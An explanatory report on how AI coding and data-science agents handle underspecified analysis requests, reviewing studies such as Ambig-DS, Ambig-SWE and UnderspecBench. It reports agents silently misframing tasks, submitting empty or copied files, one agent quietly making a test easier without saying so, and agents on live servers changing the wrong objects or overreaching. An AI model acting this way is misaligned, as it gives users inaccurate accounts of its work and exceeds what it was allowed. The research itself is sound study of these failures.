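# How far AI agents can direct their own open-ended analysis, and what human guidance they still need

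## What open-ended analysis leaves for someone to decide

An AI agent for coding or data analysis is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works in a loop. The model writes code, software runs it, and the model reads the result and picks the next step. Programmers and analysts use agents to repair software, query databases, fit statistical models and write up findings, and agents now carry out much of this work. But a request for analysis seldom specifies everything the agent needs to know. Someone has to decide what the request means, which data to use, which method suits the data and when the answer is good enough. If the person hasn't decided these things, the agent either asks or decides for itself.

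### How the loop works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Software on the user's machine assembles a prompt from the request, some standing instructions, a list of tools and a description of the folder the agent is working in. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists files. After a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model writes a message instead. The model may use that message to report finished work or to ask the user a question. Either way, the turn ends and control returns to the user.

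Engineers call the software around the model the harness. It supplies the tools, sets the permissions and determines whether the model can contact the user mid-task. It also manages what the model can read. When a long session exceeds the model's capacity, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a rival agent, warns that detailed early instructions may be lost when this happens. A restriction the user typed early in the session may therefore be missing from the prompt later, unless the user put it in a file that the harness loads every time.

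Suppose a retailer gives an agent its sales database and a one-sentence instruction to find out why repeat purchases fell. The agent finds the tables for orders and customers and writes a query to count repeat buyers each month. It confirms the fall, splits the counts by region and sales channel, and sees that most of the drop is in online orders. It then notices that deliveries slowed in the same months, fits a model, and writes a two-page report attributing the fall to slow delivery. All the code ran, and each step followed sensibly from the last, but the agent also made several decisions that the instruction had left open.

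### Five decisions inside one request

The narrowest of these decisions is which tables the agent may read and which it may change. A customer with two accounts looks like two people who each bought once, so merging duplicate accounts is reasonable preparation. The agent can do this safely in a private copy, but merging them in the live database would alter records that the shop's other systems depend on. The harness can enforce some of these limits. Claude Code has a manual mode, in which the agent asks before it edits files or runs shell commands, and a plan mode, in which it explores and proposes changes without editing source files. It can undo changes to files but, Anthropic notes, not actions on databases or other remote systems. Permission settings also apply only to kinds of action, so someone still has to tell the agent whether this retailer wants these accounts merged.

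Someone also has to define the target. "Repeat purchases" could mean the number of customers who come back, the share of new customers who order again within 90 days, or the money that returning customers spend. These can move in opposite directions. If 1,000 people make a first purchase in January and 300 return, the rate is 30 per cent. If a promotion brings in 2,000 first-time buyers in June and 400 return, the rate falls to 20 per cent even though 100 more customers came back. The measure of success also depends on whether the retailer wants to predict which customers will lapse or find a cause it can act on. A model that is good for one purpose can be useless for the other.

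Choices of this sort make up a task's framing, which turns a loose request into a definite problem, with something to predict or explain and a way to tell whether the work succeeded. A task is underspecified when the request has more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different work. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for prediction problems. The agent receives an observation *o*, made up of a prompt and a package of data, and *C(o)* is the set of framings that the two together allow. The agent should proceed if *C(o)* has one member and ask if it has more than one. The definition includes the data because they can make a vague prompt clear. For example, "predict sales" is clear if only one column could be sales. On this account, the agent is at fault when it silently misframes a task, completing a plausible but unintended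 version without saying that it made a choice. It isn't expected to guess the intended framing when the prompt and data don't determine it.

Even when the target is fixed as the share of new customers who order again within 90 days, two competent analysts could get different answers from the same tables. One might drop guest checkouts because nobody can trace them reliably, while the other matches them by email address. One might compare this spring with last spring, and the other with the previous winter. One might fit a regression across all customers, while the other compares regions where delivery slowed with regions where it did not. These are analytic choices, meaning decisions between defensible methods. Unlike questions of framing, they may not be something the user can settle. The retailer can say what it meant by "repeat", but it may have no view on how to handle guest checkouts,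 and asking would only pass the problem to someone less equipped to solve it. The two kinds of decision overlap, since leaving out guests also changes whose behaviour the study is about. But an agent can resolve framing by asking the user, whereas for analytic choices it should pick a sound method and report it openly, perhaps with the results of the alternatives.

Answering "why" involves a wider decision about which question to put to the data. Deliveries slowed, but prices may also have risen, a loyalty scheme may have ended or a competitor may have opened. A redesigned checkout page may even have stopped linking orders to accounts, in which case customers are returning as before and only the records have changed. An agent with a limited budget cannot investigate all of these, and some, like the competitor, may have left no trace in the database. Choosing among them requires a different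 ability from carrying out a set task. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) calls these abilities "investigatory" and "executional" intelligence.

The broadest decision is which project to pursue. The retailer had already decided that repeat purchases deserved a week's work. An agent given the same database and no instructions would have to judge whether repeat purchases mattered more than empty shelves or advertising costs, and when further analysis was no longer useful. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), a position paper, describes a shift towards tasks like this, in which the agent must decide what counts as success.

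A broader distinction, between planning and execution, applies across all five. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, separates planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). It finds that people make most of the planning decisions and the agent makes most of the execution decisions. The retailer's target and choice of project are clearly planning decisions, but analytic choices are harder to classify. Choosing between a regression and a regional comparison is a planning decision because it sets the approach. The exclusion of guest checkouts, however, may appear only as a condition in a database query, where it looks like ordinary code. Someone who means to hand over only the execution can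 therefore hand over analytic choices they meant to keep.

### Problem formulation before agents

People faced all of these decisions before AI. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes them in a company where people did all the work. One of the researchers spent six months of 2017 as a data scientist in a large American e-commerce and media firm, and the paper follows a project at a subsidiary it calls CarCorp. CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its project manager wanted dealers to keep buying these "leads", and so asked the data scientists to help improve their quality.

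Nobody agreed at first on what made a lead good. Some on the business side pointed to the person's salary, others to whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They settled on whether the dealer could finance the person. Since dealers had different approval rules, the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them. That required records of past decisions, which few dealers shared, so the teams turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, but market research and conventional wisdom in the trade both suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of approval. The task then became sorting people into those above 500 and those below. Too many records were in the 476 to 525 range, which included scores on both sides of 500, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. Two months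 after the team decided against buying more data, the company halted the project.

Each substitution was a reasonable response to an obstacle, yet the last version of the problem would have treated people quite differently from the first. Matching sends nearly every applicant to some dealer, whereas a cut-off at 500 might keep applicants below it from ever reaching one. Passi and Barocas decline to call either version fairer, because matching gives individuals more chances but also reproduces whatever biases the dealers already had. They conclude that formulating a problem involves discretion and negotiation, and that the available data shape the question as much as the goal does. When a business analyst they interviewed explained the failure, he talked about how hard it is to separate bad credit from slightly less bad credit. He was judging the project by its final formulation and left out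 the aim of supplying better leads.

This is one project in one firm and it involves no agents, though the two researchers saw similar dynamics in other projects there. An agent would be under the same pressure. If the retailer's database has delivery dates but no record of complaints, the agent will use delivery time as a proxy for customer satisfaction because that data is available. At CarCorp, the substitutions came up in discussions among managers, analysts and data scientists, any of whom could object. But an agent can make a similar series of substitutions within a single turn, and the retailer may learn of them only if the final message includes them.

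### What a benchmark with a fixed question cannot measure

Researchers mostly compare agents on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. To score thousands of runs with little effort, the designers need a known target and metric, and they state both in the prompt to be fair to the agents. To turn the retailer's request into a benchmark task, they would name the orders table, define a repeat purchase as a second order within 90 days, ask for a prediction for each customer and say that accuracy decides the score. In the notation above, *C(o)* would then have exactly one member. An agent that would have asked about the definition can get the same score as one that would never have noticed the problem, and making the modelling harder does not help tell them apart. Stoisser and colleagues make this criticism of the main data-science benchmarks, including DSBench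 and MLE-bench, which specify what to predict, what to optimise and how to measure it.

The gap extends beyond those two. In *Measuring Data Science Automation*, Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi (2025) sorted existing evaluations by the activities they cover. They found that the evaluations concentrated heavily on goal-oriented work, such as preparing data or building a model for a preset target, and that only a few studies emphasized interpreting a client's needs or exploring data for possible uses. Most evaluations also tested either an assistant following steps that a human had laid down or an agent working entirely alone. These evaluations leave out the case where the retailer and the agent work out the task together, although a handful of studies simulate a user to test this. They add that some benchmarks score against one human-made answer where no single right answer exists.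 An agent that made a different but defensible analytic choice would lose marks.

The systems themselves have a similar emphasis. Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 of them in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* and found that most concentrate on exploratory analysis, charts and modelling, with little support for understanding the business problem. This is consistent with Testini and colleagues' finding that evaluations neglect exploration, because they mean finding goals, sources and uses that nobody has specified yet, while Rahman and colleagues mean summarising and plotting the data in hand.

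A high benchmark score is still good evidence that an agent can carry out the retailer's analysis once someone has defined it.

### Levels of autonomy

*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to describe how work is divided between people and agents. It models its levels on the six-level standard for self-driving cars, which the car industry adopted because "self-driving" had come to cover everything from driver assistance to high autonomy. The paper argues that "data agent" is used just as loosely. The last column below applies its levels to the retailer.

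| Level | What the agent does | What the person still does | The retailer's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, no autonomy | Nothing | All of the work | An analyst writes every query |
| L1, assistance | Answers prompts with text or code, with no access to the data systems | Plans, runs and checks everything | The analyst asks for a query, then runs it and checks it |
| L2, partial autonomy | Runs code and tools, and corrects itself from the results, inside a set pipeline | Designs and manages the pipeline | The analyst lays out the stages and the agent carries them out |
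| L3, conditional autonomy | Designs and runs the whole pipeline from a general goal | Supervises | The one sentence is enough to start, and the analyst oversees the work |
| L4, high autonomy | Watches the data and finds problems unprompted | Receives the results | The agent reports the fall before anyone asks |
| L5, full autonomy | Invents new methods | Nothing | The agent devises a new way to study customer loyalty |

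Zhu and colleagues put most of the systems they reviewed at L1 or L2. They classed a smaller group as "Proto-L3", including the research systems Data Interpreter and DeepAnalyze and commercial products from Google and Snowflake. They found no complete L3 system. Their example of an L3 goal, "analyze customer churn", is close to the retailer's goal. In their view, the Proto-L3 systems fell short because most relied on operations that people had defined in advance, handled only part of the data work, and tended to patch the latest error when they needed to rethink the strategy. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by several of the same researchers, still described L3, where people review plans and outcomes, as the research frontier in February 2026.

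Those placements are dated, and they only partly bear on the retailer's problem. The survey's Proto-L3 list consists of specialised data systems and includes no general coding agents such as Codex or Claude Code, which write whatever code a job seems to need. Full L3 also requires breadth, including tuning and repairing the database itself, which the retailer did not ask for. An agent could fall short of L3 because it lacks that breadth and still explain well why customers stopped coming back.

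More fundamentally, the scheme has no separate symbol for the step from "repeat purchases fell" to a definite target and measure. In Zhu and colleagues' formal definitions, the task is an input at every level up to L3, and the agent discovers one for itself only at L4. Between L1 and L3, the agent takes over the execution of the pipeline and then its design. At L3, choosing the target and measure is treated as part of how the agent interprets a high-level goal. An agent that asks which definition of a repeat purchase the retailer uses and an agent that picks one without mentioning it could therefore both be at L3.

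## What data-science agents do when the target or success measure is missing

Stoisser and colleagues built Ambig-DS, released in May 2026, to test whether agents ask about a missing detail or silently fill it in. They took prediction tasks that state what to predict and how the result will be scored, made a second version of each with one of those details removed, and gave both versions to the same agents.

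Stoisser and colleagues propose that an agent should ask exactly when *C(o)*, the set of possible framings, has more than one member. To apply this rule, they reduce a framing to two variables, θ = (*T*, *M*). *T* is the prediction target. *M* is the evaluation objective and the form of output it requires, since some measures need probabilities and others need yes-or-no labels. They write θ\* for the framing the task's owner intended and θ̂ for the one the agent adopts. A silent misframing occurs when the agent goes ahead without asking and θ̂ ≠ θ\*.

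The benchmark takes θ\* from the original task and uses it only for scoring, so an agent that guesses it correctly has still broken the rule. Which framings belong in *C(o)* is also a matter of judgement. Human reviewers and language models checked that each edited task had at least two plausible framings, that neither the prompt nor the data revealed the answer, that the choice of framing affected the work, and that the edit had removed nothing else. Models from three companies agreed with the final human-reviewed decision to keep or reject a task in 80 to 85 per cent of cases.

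### How the tasks lost their target or metric

The target suite has 51 tasks from DSBench, in which an agent trains a model on a table and predicts one column for new rows. The researchers renamed the true target val_1 or val_2 and gave the other name to a decoy column. They replaced the remaining column names with codes such as f_01 and edited the prompt so it no longer identified the target. The new rows contain neither val_1 nor val_2.

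The decoy had to be as reasonable for an agent to predict as the true target. To make one, the researchers gave each row a score by standardising and adding up features that correlate only weakly with the true target. They then assigned the true target's values to the rows in order of score, with the smallest value going to the lowest-scoring row. If the true values in three rows are 10, 50 and 200, the decoy contains the same three values, but the row that had 10 may now have 200. They then adjusted the amount of noise in the decoy until a standard model could predict it about as well as the target. The model's scores on the two columns were within 0.10 of each other in 44 of the 51 tasks, and differed by up to 0.30 in the other seven. Six methods of guessing the true column, some of them using strong language models, were right between 49 and 63 per cent of the time, and none was reliably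 better than chance.

One of these tasks asks for a forecast of hourly bike rentals. In the original, the prompt names the target column, "count". In the twin, that column is called val_1, the decoy is called val_2, and the prompt asks only for a "value". An agent running Gemini 3 Flash guessed that the two columns were casual and registered riders, which appear in the original dataset, and added them to make a new target. Its score fell from 0.937 to 0.692. The columns held the same values in a different order, which two separate groups of riders would be very unlikely to produce, so comparing them would have given the agent strong evidence against its guess.

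The metric suite has 61 competitions from MLE-bench, in which the researchers edited only the prompt. In one competition, the task is to identify aerial photographs that contain a cactus. The original prompt specifies scoring by ROC-AUC, a measure of how reliably the predictions rank photographs with a cactus above those without one, so the agent should submit a probability for each image. The edited prompt states only that the organisers will use "a standard evaluation procedure for this task". The images and the columns of the submission file are unchanged, but the prompt no longer indicates whether to submit probabilities or yes-or-no answers. Yes-or-no answers lose most of the ranking information that ROC-AUC measures. In a similar competition about requests for free pizza, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted zeros and ones when the hidden measure was ROC-AUC, and its score fell from 0.589 to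 0.340.

### What the agents submitted

Each task ran in three conditions. In Full, the agent got the original task. In Ambig., it got the twin and could not ask questions, but it could decline the task or flag its assumption in the final answer. In Ask, it got the twin and could look at the data, then send one question of under 50 words to another model that had the answer. All five models ran in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents. Scores run from 0 to 1.

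| Model | Target suite: Full / Ambig. / Ask | Wrong target in Ambig. | Metric suite: Full / Ambig. / Ask | Silent failure in Ambig. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.61 | 43% | 0.31 / 0.22 / 0.31 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.49 / 0.39 / 0.45 | 47% | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.10 | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.56 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 59% | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.26 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 / 0.49 / 0.60 | 39% | 0.27 / 0.23 / 0.27 | 46% |
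| GPT-5.4 | 0.61 / 0.32 / 0.52 | 63% | 0.26 / 0.22 / 0.26 | 19% |

Every model scored lower in both suites, and none of the drops looks like chance. The wrong-target rates of 39 to 63 per cent are less informative than they seem, because an agent that can't tell two columns apart and doesn't ask will be wrong about half the time, however well it builds models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than that, with only about 30 per cent of their valid submissions predicting the intended column. Always choosing val_2 would have been right on 39 per cent of tasks. Invented targets like the bike-sharing sum may explain the difference, since they are wrong whichever column is the true one.

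The agents' disclosures are better evidence. Stoisser and colleagues had a model judge, a language model that grades another model's work, read each agent's working and final answer. On the target suite, Gemini 3 Flash explicitly named the ambiguity in its working in 64 per cent of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 per cent and GPT-5.4 in 30 per cent, while the two smallest models almost never did. Yet GPT-5.4 invited the user to correct its assumption in only 4 per cent of final answers, and the other four models never did. So in some of these failures, the agent had already noticed the problem.

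"Silent" slightly overstates how some agents behaved. Gemini 3 Flash stated its chosen framing in 75 per cent of final answers and GPT-5.4 in 65 per cent, though neither presented it as open to change. A client who knew the data might catch the mistake from that statement, but would have had little chance of doing so with Claude Haiku 4.5, which gave no sign of having assumed anything in 88 per cent of its answers.

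On the metric suite, hardly any run showed that the agent had noticed the metric was missing. But the silent-failure rate of 16 to 62 per cent combines two kinds of failure. In 5 to 18 per cent of runs, the agent built a real model for the wrong measure, which is misframing. In 8 to 49 per cent, it did no real modelling and submitted something like a copied sample file or the same value for every row. A missing metric is a poor explanation for most of these empty submissions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was able to ask questions, it asked one on every ambiguous task in this suite, yet its rate of empty submissions stayed at 33 per cent. GPT-5.4 Nano's rate fell only from 49 to 46 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, with a fall from 21 to 5 per cent. For the other four models, the misframing rate alone, 5 to 13 per cent, is a fairer estimate of how often they went wrong because the metric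 was missing.

### One question, and when the agents asked it

A single question recovered roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the lost score on the target suite and at least three quarters on the metric suite. The share of runs that predicted the intended target rose from 26–55 per cent to 71–96 per cent. GPT-5.4 still chose the wrong target more often than any other model, on 24 per cent of the ambiguous target tasks, although it asked a question on 94 per cent of them. The answering model named the target only if the question was about the target, so GPT-5.4 must sometimes have asked about something else or failed to use the answer. The column names were still coded in the Ask condition, which may explain part of the score that no model recovered.

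Recovery matters only if the agent knows when to ask. Stoisser and colleagues tested this by also letting the agent ask a question on the original, clear tasks, under two different instructions. The permissive instruction told the agent that it could ask one question or write "NONE". The conservative one added that it should ask only if it could not solve the task from the prompt and data, and that unnecessary questions would carry a penalty. Each cell below gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, then the percentage of clear ones. A perfect agent would score 100 / 0.

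| Model | Target, permissive | Target, conservative | Metric, permissive | Metric, conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

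Under the permissive instruction, most models asked questions almost regardless of the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked every time, so its questions don't show that it had noticed anything missing. On the clear target tasks, it asked about style preferences in 88 per cent of runs. The conservative instruction removed nearly all the unnecessary questions, but also many of the necessary ones. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano never asked a question under this instruction when the metric was missing.

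Stoisser and colleagues conclude that no combination of model and instruction was reliable on both suites. But Gemini 3.1 Pro came fairly close under the conservative instruction, and the collapse of the other models partly reflects the instruction's wording. An agent can finish a competition entry without knowing the metric, so telling it to ask only when it cannot solve the task gives it some permission to pick a default. Whether that is a bad policy depends on how much harm a wrong guess does compared with interrupting the user, and Ambig-DS doesn't measure either.

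### How the design shapes the results

The design of the decoys determines both how often agents choose the wrong target and how much a wrong choice lowers their score. The decoys have almost no correlation with the true targets (the median is 0.02), so a model trained on one is nearly useless for the intended task. In the Ambig. condition, runs with the wrong target scored between 0.13 and 0.17 on average, against 0.70 to 0.85 for runs with the right one. Rival targets in a real database, such as the number of returning customers and the money they spend, are usually more closely related, so a wrong choice would lower the score less. Real columns also have names, which would help an agent guess correctly. But the decoys make the ambiguity easy to notice, because the two candidate columns are anonymous, contain the same set of values, and are both missing from the new rows. That may be why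 the conservative instruction reduced questions about the target less than questions about the metric, where the only sign of ambiguity is a vague sentence.

People do leave out this kind of information in practice. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They kept the conversations in which a researcher had reworded a question after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording added information missing from the first. A third of those 176 first questions had left out preferences, such as the criteria for judging an answer, which is close to a missing metric. The sample contains only reworded questions, so it can't show how common such omissions are overall. When Wen and colleagues removed the same types of detail from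 benchmark questions, three agents, one of them built on GPT-5.4, mostly carried on without asking for the missing information.

In a physics comparison, *Agentic AI for Gravitational Wave Data Analysis* (2026), two coding agents received the same instruction about the range of signal strengths to test. Codex followed it literally, while Claude Code raised the lower limit to 8, the threshold for detecting a signal, which gave a cleaner result but made the test easier. Neither agent mentioned that it had made a choice. This is only one incident, but the ambiguity in the instruction was unplanned.

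Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025) argue in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?* that people querying data often leave details implicit because they expect the system to help settle them. A retailer who asks about "recent customers" may be happy with any sensible cut-off, and may also leave the choice between equally valid methods to the agent. The rule of asking whenever *C(o)* has two members would then annoy the user for no benefit. This objection is weaker for the gaps in Ambig-DS, because the reviewers kept only tasks in which the missing detail changed what a competent analyst should do. Even when the agent doesn't need to ask, it should still report the choice it made.

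The answering model is a more serious problem for the recovery figures because it was always available, always truthful and could identify every column. *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "oracle leakage" for cases where a simulated user reveals more than a real one would. It measures leakage as the agent's success rate with the simulated user minus its success rate with a perfect stand-in for the real one. Ambig-DS limits leakage by restricting replies to the literal question, and replacing the answering model with GPT-5.4 changed Claude Haiku 4.5's gain on the target suite only from 0.20 to 0.18. That check shows that the choice of answering model mattered little, but not that a person would know the answer. Someone who commissioned the bike forecast, for example, would know that total rentals mattered but might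 not know what val_1 contained.

Questions about metrics are harder still for a client, who may never have heard of ROC-AUC. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, makes the general point that even a question about exactly the right information is of little use if the user can't answer it. An agent would do better to ask the retailer whether it wants a ranked list of customers to contact or a yes-or-no decision about each, and work out the metric from the answer. Users may also be distracted. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a method for choosing questions still had the best or nearly the best accuracy when a simulated user dismissed a fifth of them with replies like "Just go with your best guess." But that test used older Llama models on question answering, so it gives little evidence of how much of the recovery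 in Ambig-DS would hold up with a real client. A longer exchange, on the other hand, might recover more than the single question agents were allowed. Stoisser and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound on what agents could recover in practice.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of Ambig-DS on later models, and two studies from autumn 2026 come closest. In one of them, *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information from 48 general computer tasks, such as setting folder permissions, and ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses. Success fell from 76.5 per cent with full instructions to 25.0 per cent when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5 per cent when it was missing. Part of that fall comes from the test's design, because nobody answered the agents' questions and a run that stopped to ask counted as a failure.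 Huang and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success by 24.1 percentage points when the goal was missing but only 6.6 when it was ambiguous, so the agents probably asked much more often when the goal was missing. Ambig-DS studies the ambiguous case. The rate of asking also depended on the harness, averaging 26.6 per cent of runs in NullClaw and 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three across all the incomplete versions of the tasks. A result from OpenCode alone, like the one in Ambig-DS, may therefore not hold for the same model in another harness.

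Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested newer models on a realistic choice of target, with no decoys. In one setting, staff at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. A useful model would predict how likely a child is to be referred again if staff do *not* investigate. This is E[*Y*(0) | *X*], where *Y* is whether the child is referred again and *X* is the child's recorded features. But the records include children whom staff did investigate, and the help that followed may have lowered their risk. A model trained on all the records estimates E[*Y* | *X*], the chance of another referral under past decisions, so it will wrongly rate children who responded well to help as safe to leave alone. One remedy is to train only on the cases that staff did not investigate. This works if the recorded features capture whatever influenced both the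 decision and the outcome, and if staff chose not to investigate some children of every type.

When given a description of the data but no hint about this problem, six older models never wrote suitable code for the hotline task or a similar healthcare task, but did so in 20 per cent of responses on a job-training task. Five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote suitable code in 23 per cent of responses on the hotline task, 2 per cent on the healthcare task and 78 per cent on the job-training task. Zhang and Coston suspect that models did better on the job-training task because economists have written so much about its dataset. Results also varied among the newer models, with Opus 5.5 writing suitable code in 24 of 30 responses on the hotline task and Fable 5.1 in 7.

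The newer models were much more open about the limitation than about the choices in Ambig-DS, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In 86 of 150 hotline responses, they described the problem in their explanation but did not fix it in the code. In 63 of those 86, they explicitly stated that the predictions did not show what would happen without an investigation. A client who read that could ask for a different model. The newer models mentioned the problem less often in healthcare, in 42 per cent of responses.

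The results changed almost completely when the prompt explained in ordinary language how the decision affects the outcome and when staff would use the predictions, still without naming the target. The newer models then wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses, and the older ones in 51 to 57 per cent. Zhang and Coston didn't run the code. They also gave the models no one to question, so the study can't show whether the models would have asked for the context they lacked.

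## When coding agents ask, guess or stop

Stoisser and colleagues' rule is to ask whenever a request has more than one reasonable framing. It doesn't account for the burden of asking or the harm from a wrong guess. Under a decision-theory rule that includes both, an agent should ask when the value of information exceeds the burden of asking. The value of information is the expected loss from acting on the agent's best guess, minus the expected loss if the agent knew the true reading.

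### What a question is worth

Suppose the retailer's agent estimates a 30 per cent chance that it has misread "repeat purchases", and a misreading would waste 10 hours. Acting on its best guess would then waste 0.3 × 10 = 3 hours on average. If asking takes half an hour and the answer removes the risk, asking saves 2.5 hours on average. Asking breaks even when the chance of misreading is 5 per cent, because 0.05 × 10 hours is half an hour. Below that, the agent should act on its guess and report it.

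This sum counts every hour equally. If the 10 hours are cheap computing time and the half-hour belongs to a busy manager, the break-even chance rises. It falls sharply when the agent can't undo a mistake. Suppose a misreading would lead the agent to merge the wrong customer accounts in the live database, and repairing the records would take 500 hours. The break-even chance is then 0.1 per cent, so the agent should ask even when it is 99 per cent sure. Merging the accounts in a private copy first would reduce the possible loss.

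A question helps an agent only if the answer could change what the agent does. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) bases a benchmark on this idea, in which a simulated person holds facts that are missing from the records. The value of each fact is the extra loss that can result if the agent never learns it. Some facts are controls that don't change the best plan, so an agent that asks about everything gains nothing from those questions.

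Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turned the rule into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then drafts some questions, imagines the possible answers to each, and re-estimates the probabilities after each answer. If *V*(*b*) is the expected payoff of the best action under the current beliefs *b*, a question *q* has the net value

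VoI(*q*) − *c* = Σ *p*(*y*) *V*(*b_y*) − *V*(*b*) − *c*,

where *y* runs over the possible answers, *b_y* is the model's belief after hearing *y*, and *c* is the cost of asking. The model asks the question with the highest net value, and acts once no question has a positive one.

The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence drops below a fixed threshold, regardless of the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, identifying an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10, so the same doubt justified more questions about the disease. Other tests covered flight booking and online shopping. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the tests supplied a list of possible answers and a known payoff for each. A coding agent has to estimate both, and it can't assign a probability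 to an interpretation of the request that it hasn't noticed.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) splits the handling of missing information into three steps: detecting the gap, asking about it, and using the answer. The study used 500 real issues from Python projects, mostly bug reports, each with tests that check a repair. GPT-4o summarized each issue, keeping the general problem but leaving out the details needed to solve it. The summaries contained less code and fewer error messages than the vague reports people naturally write, so the gaps should have been fairly easy to spot.

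Each agent attempted the full issues, the summaries alone, and the summaries with a simulated user who could answer questions. Answers raised the success rate by up to 74 per cent in relative terms over the summaries alone. A gain of that size would take an agent from solving 20 per cent of the issues to about 35 per cent. Every model improved, but none matched its score on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of its full-issue score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54 per cent.

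The 74 per cent figure shows how much answers help an agent that has to ask questions. The prompt told agents that the user was holding back useful details and required them to ask, because most models otherwise hardly ever did. The simulated user could also pass on developers' hints and the locations of the files to change, which a person reporting a bug may not know.

A separate experiment tested whether agents could detect missing details. Agents received either a full issue or a summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told them to ask if critical details were missing, while a strongly worded one told them that their success depended on having every relevant detail. Each cell below gives the percentage of summaries on which the agent failed to ask, then the percentage of full issues on which it asked needlessly, so a perfect score is 0 / 0.

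| Model | Neutral prompt | Strong prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 / 8 | 18 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81 / 0 | 10 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97 / 0 | 66 / 6 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31 / 30 | 94 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57 / 46 | 6 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds under the stronger prompt. The prompt mostly changed how often Llama asked questions, largely regardless of whether anything was missing. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although it was one of the better models in the group at programming. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that studied the code for longer before asking would have scored worse. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

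The literature-search agents in Wen and colleagues' October 2026 study had a similar weakness and mostly carried on without asking. The researchers sorted responses to incomplete questions into three groups: "ask", where the agent requested clarification; "assume", where it stated an assumption and carried on; and "unaware", where it gave no sign of seeing a gap. "Unaware" was the most common response for all three agents. When agents recognised a gap, they usually stated an assumption.

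When the question was missing a detail, the reports covered less of what the complete question required, especially if the detail was the scope or a technical term. Their citations still supported the claims about as well as before, so a reader who checked the sources would not have discovered that the report answered a different question.

Stating an assumption didn't keep scores from falling either. For three of the four kinds of incomplete question, scores fell further in "assume" runs than in "unaware" runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may overlook mild gaps, where a guess is likely to be right, and notice severe ones. The two groups of runs involved different questions, so comparing them can't show that stating an assumption lowers quality. The scores also don't count the benefit of letting the reader catch a wrong assumption.

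### Wrong guesses on live systems

An agent that runs a company's servers can delete something permanently, whereas a poor report can be rewritten. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied this kind of server work with UnderspecBench, a benchmark released in July 2026. It has 69 operations tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each task comes in 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about the intended action, four about its target, and two levels of potential damage. The clearest wording names one object, while the vaguest uses a phrase like "the old one" when several objects fit. The system and the correct action stay the same across all 32 wordings, so differences in behaviour come from the wording.

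Five combinations of model and harness were tested on every wording in sealed environments, with confirmation prompts switched off. Scripts compared the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required. Agents did one or both in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs where they acted, and in 27.0 to 46.3 per cent of all runs.

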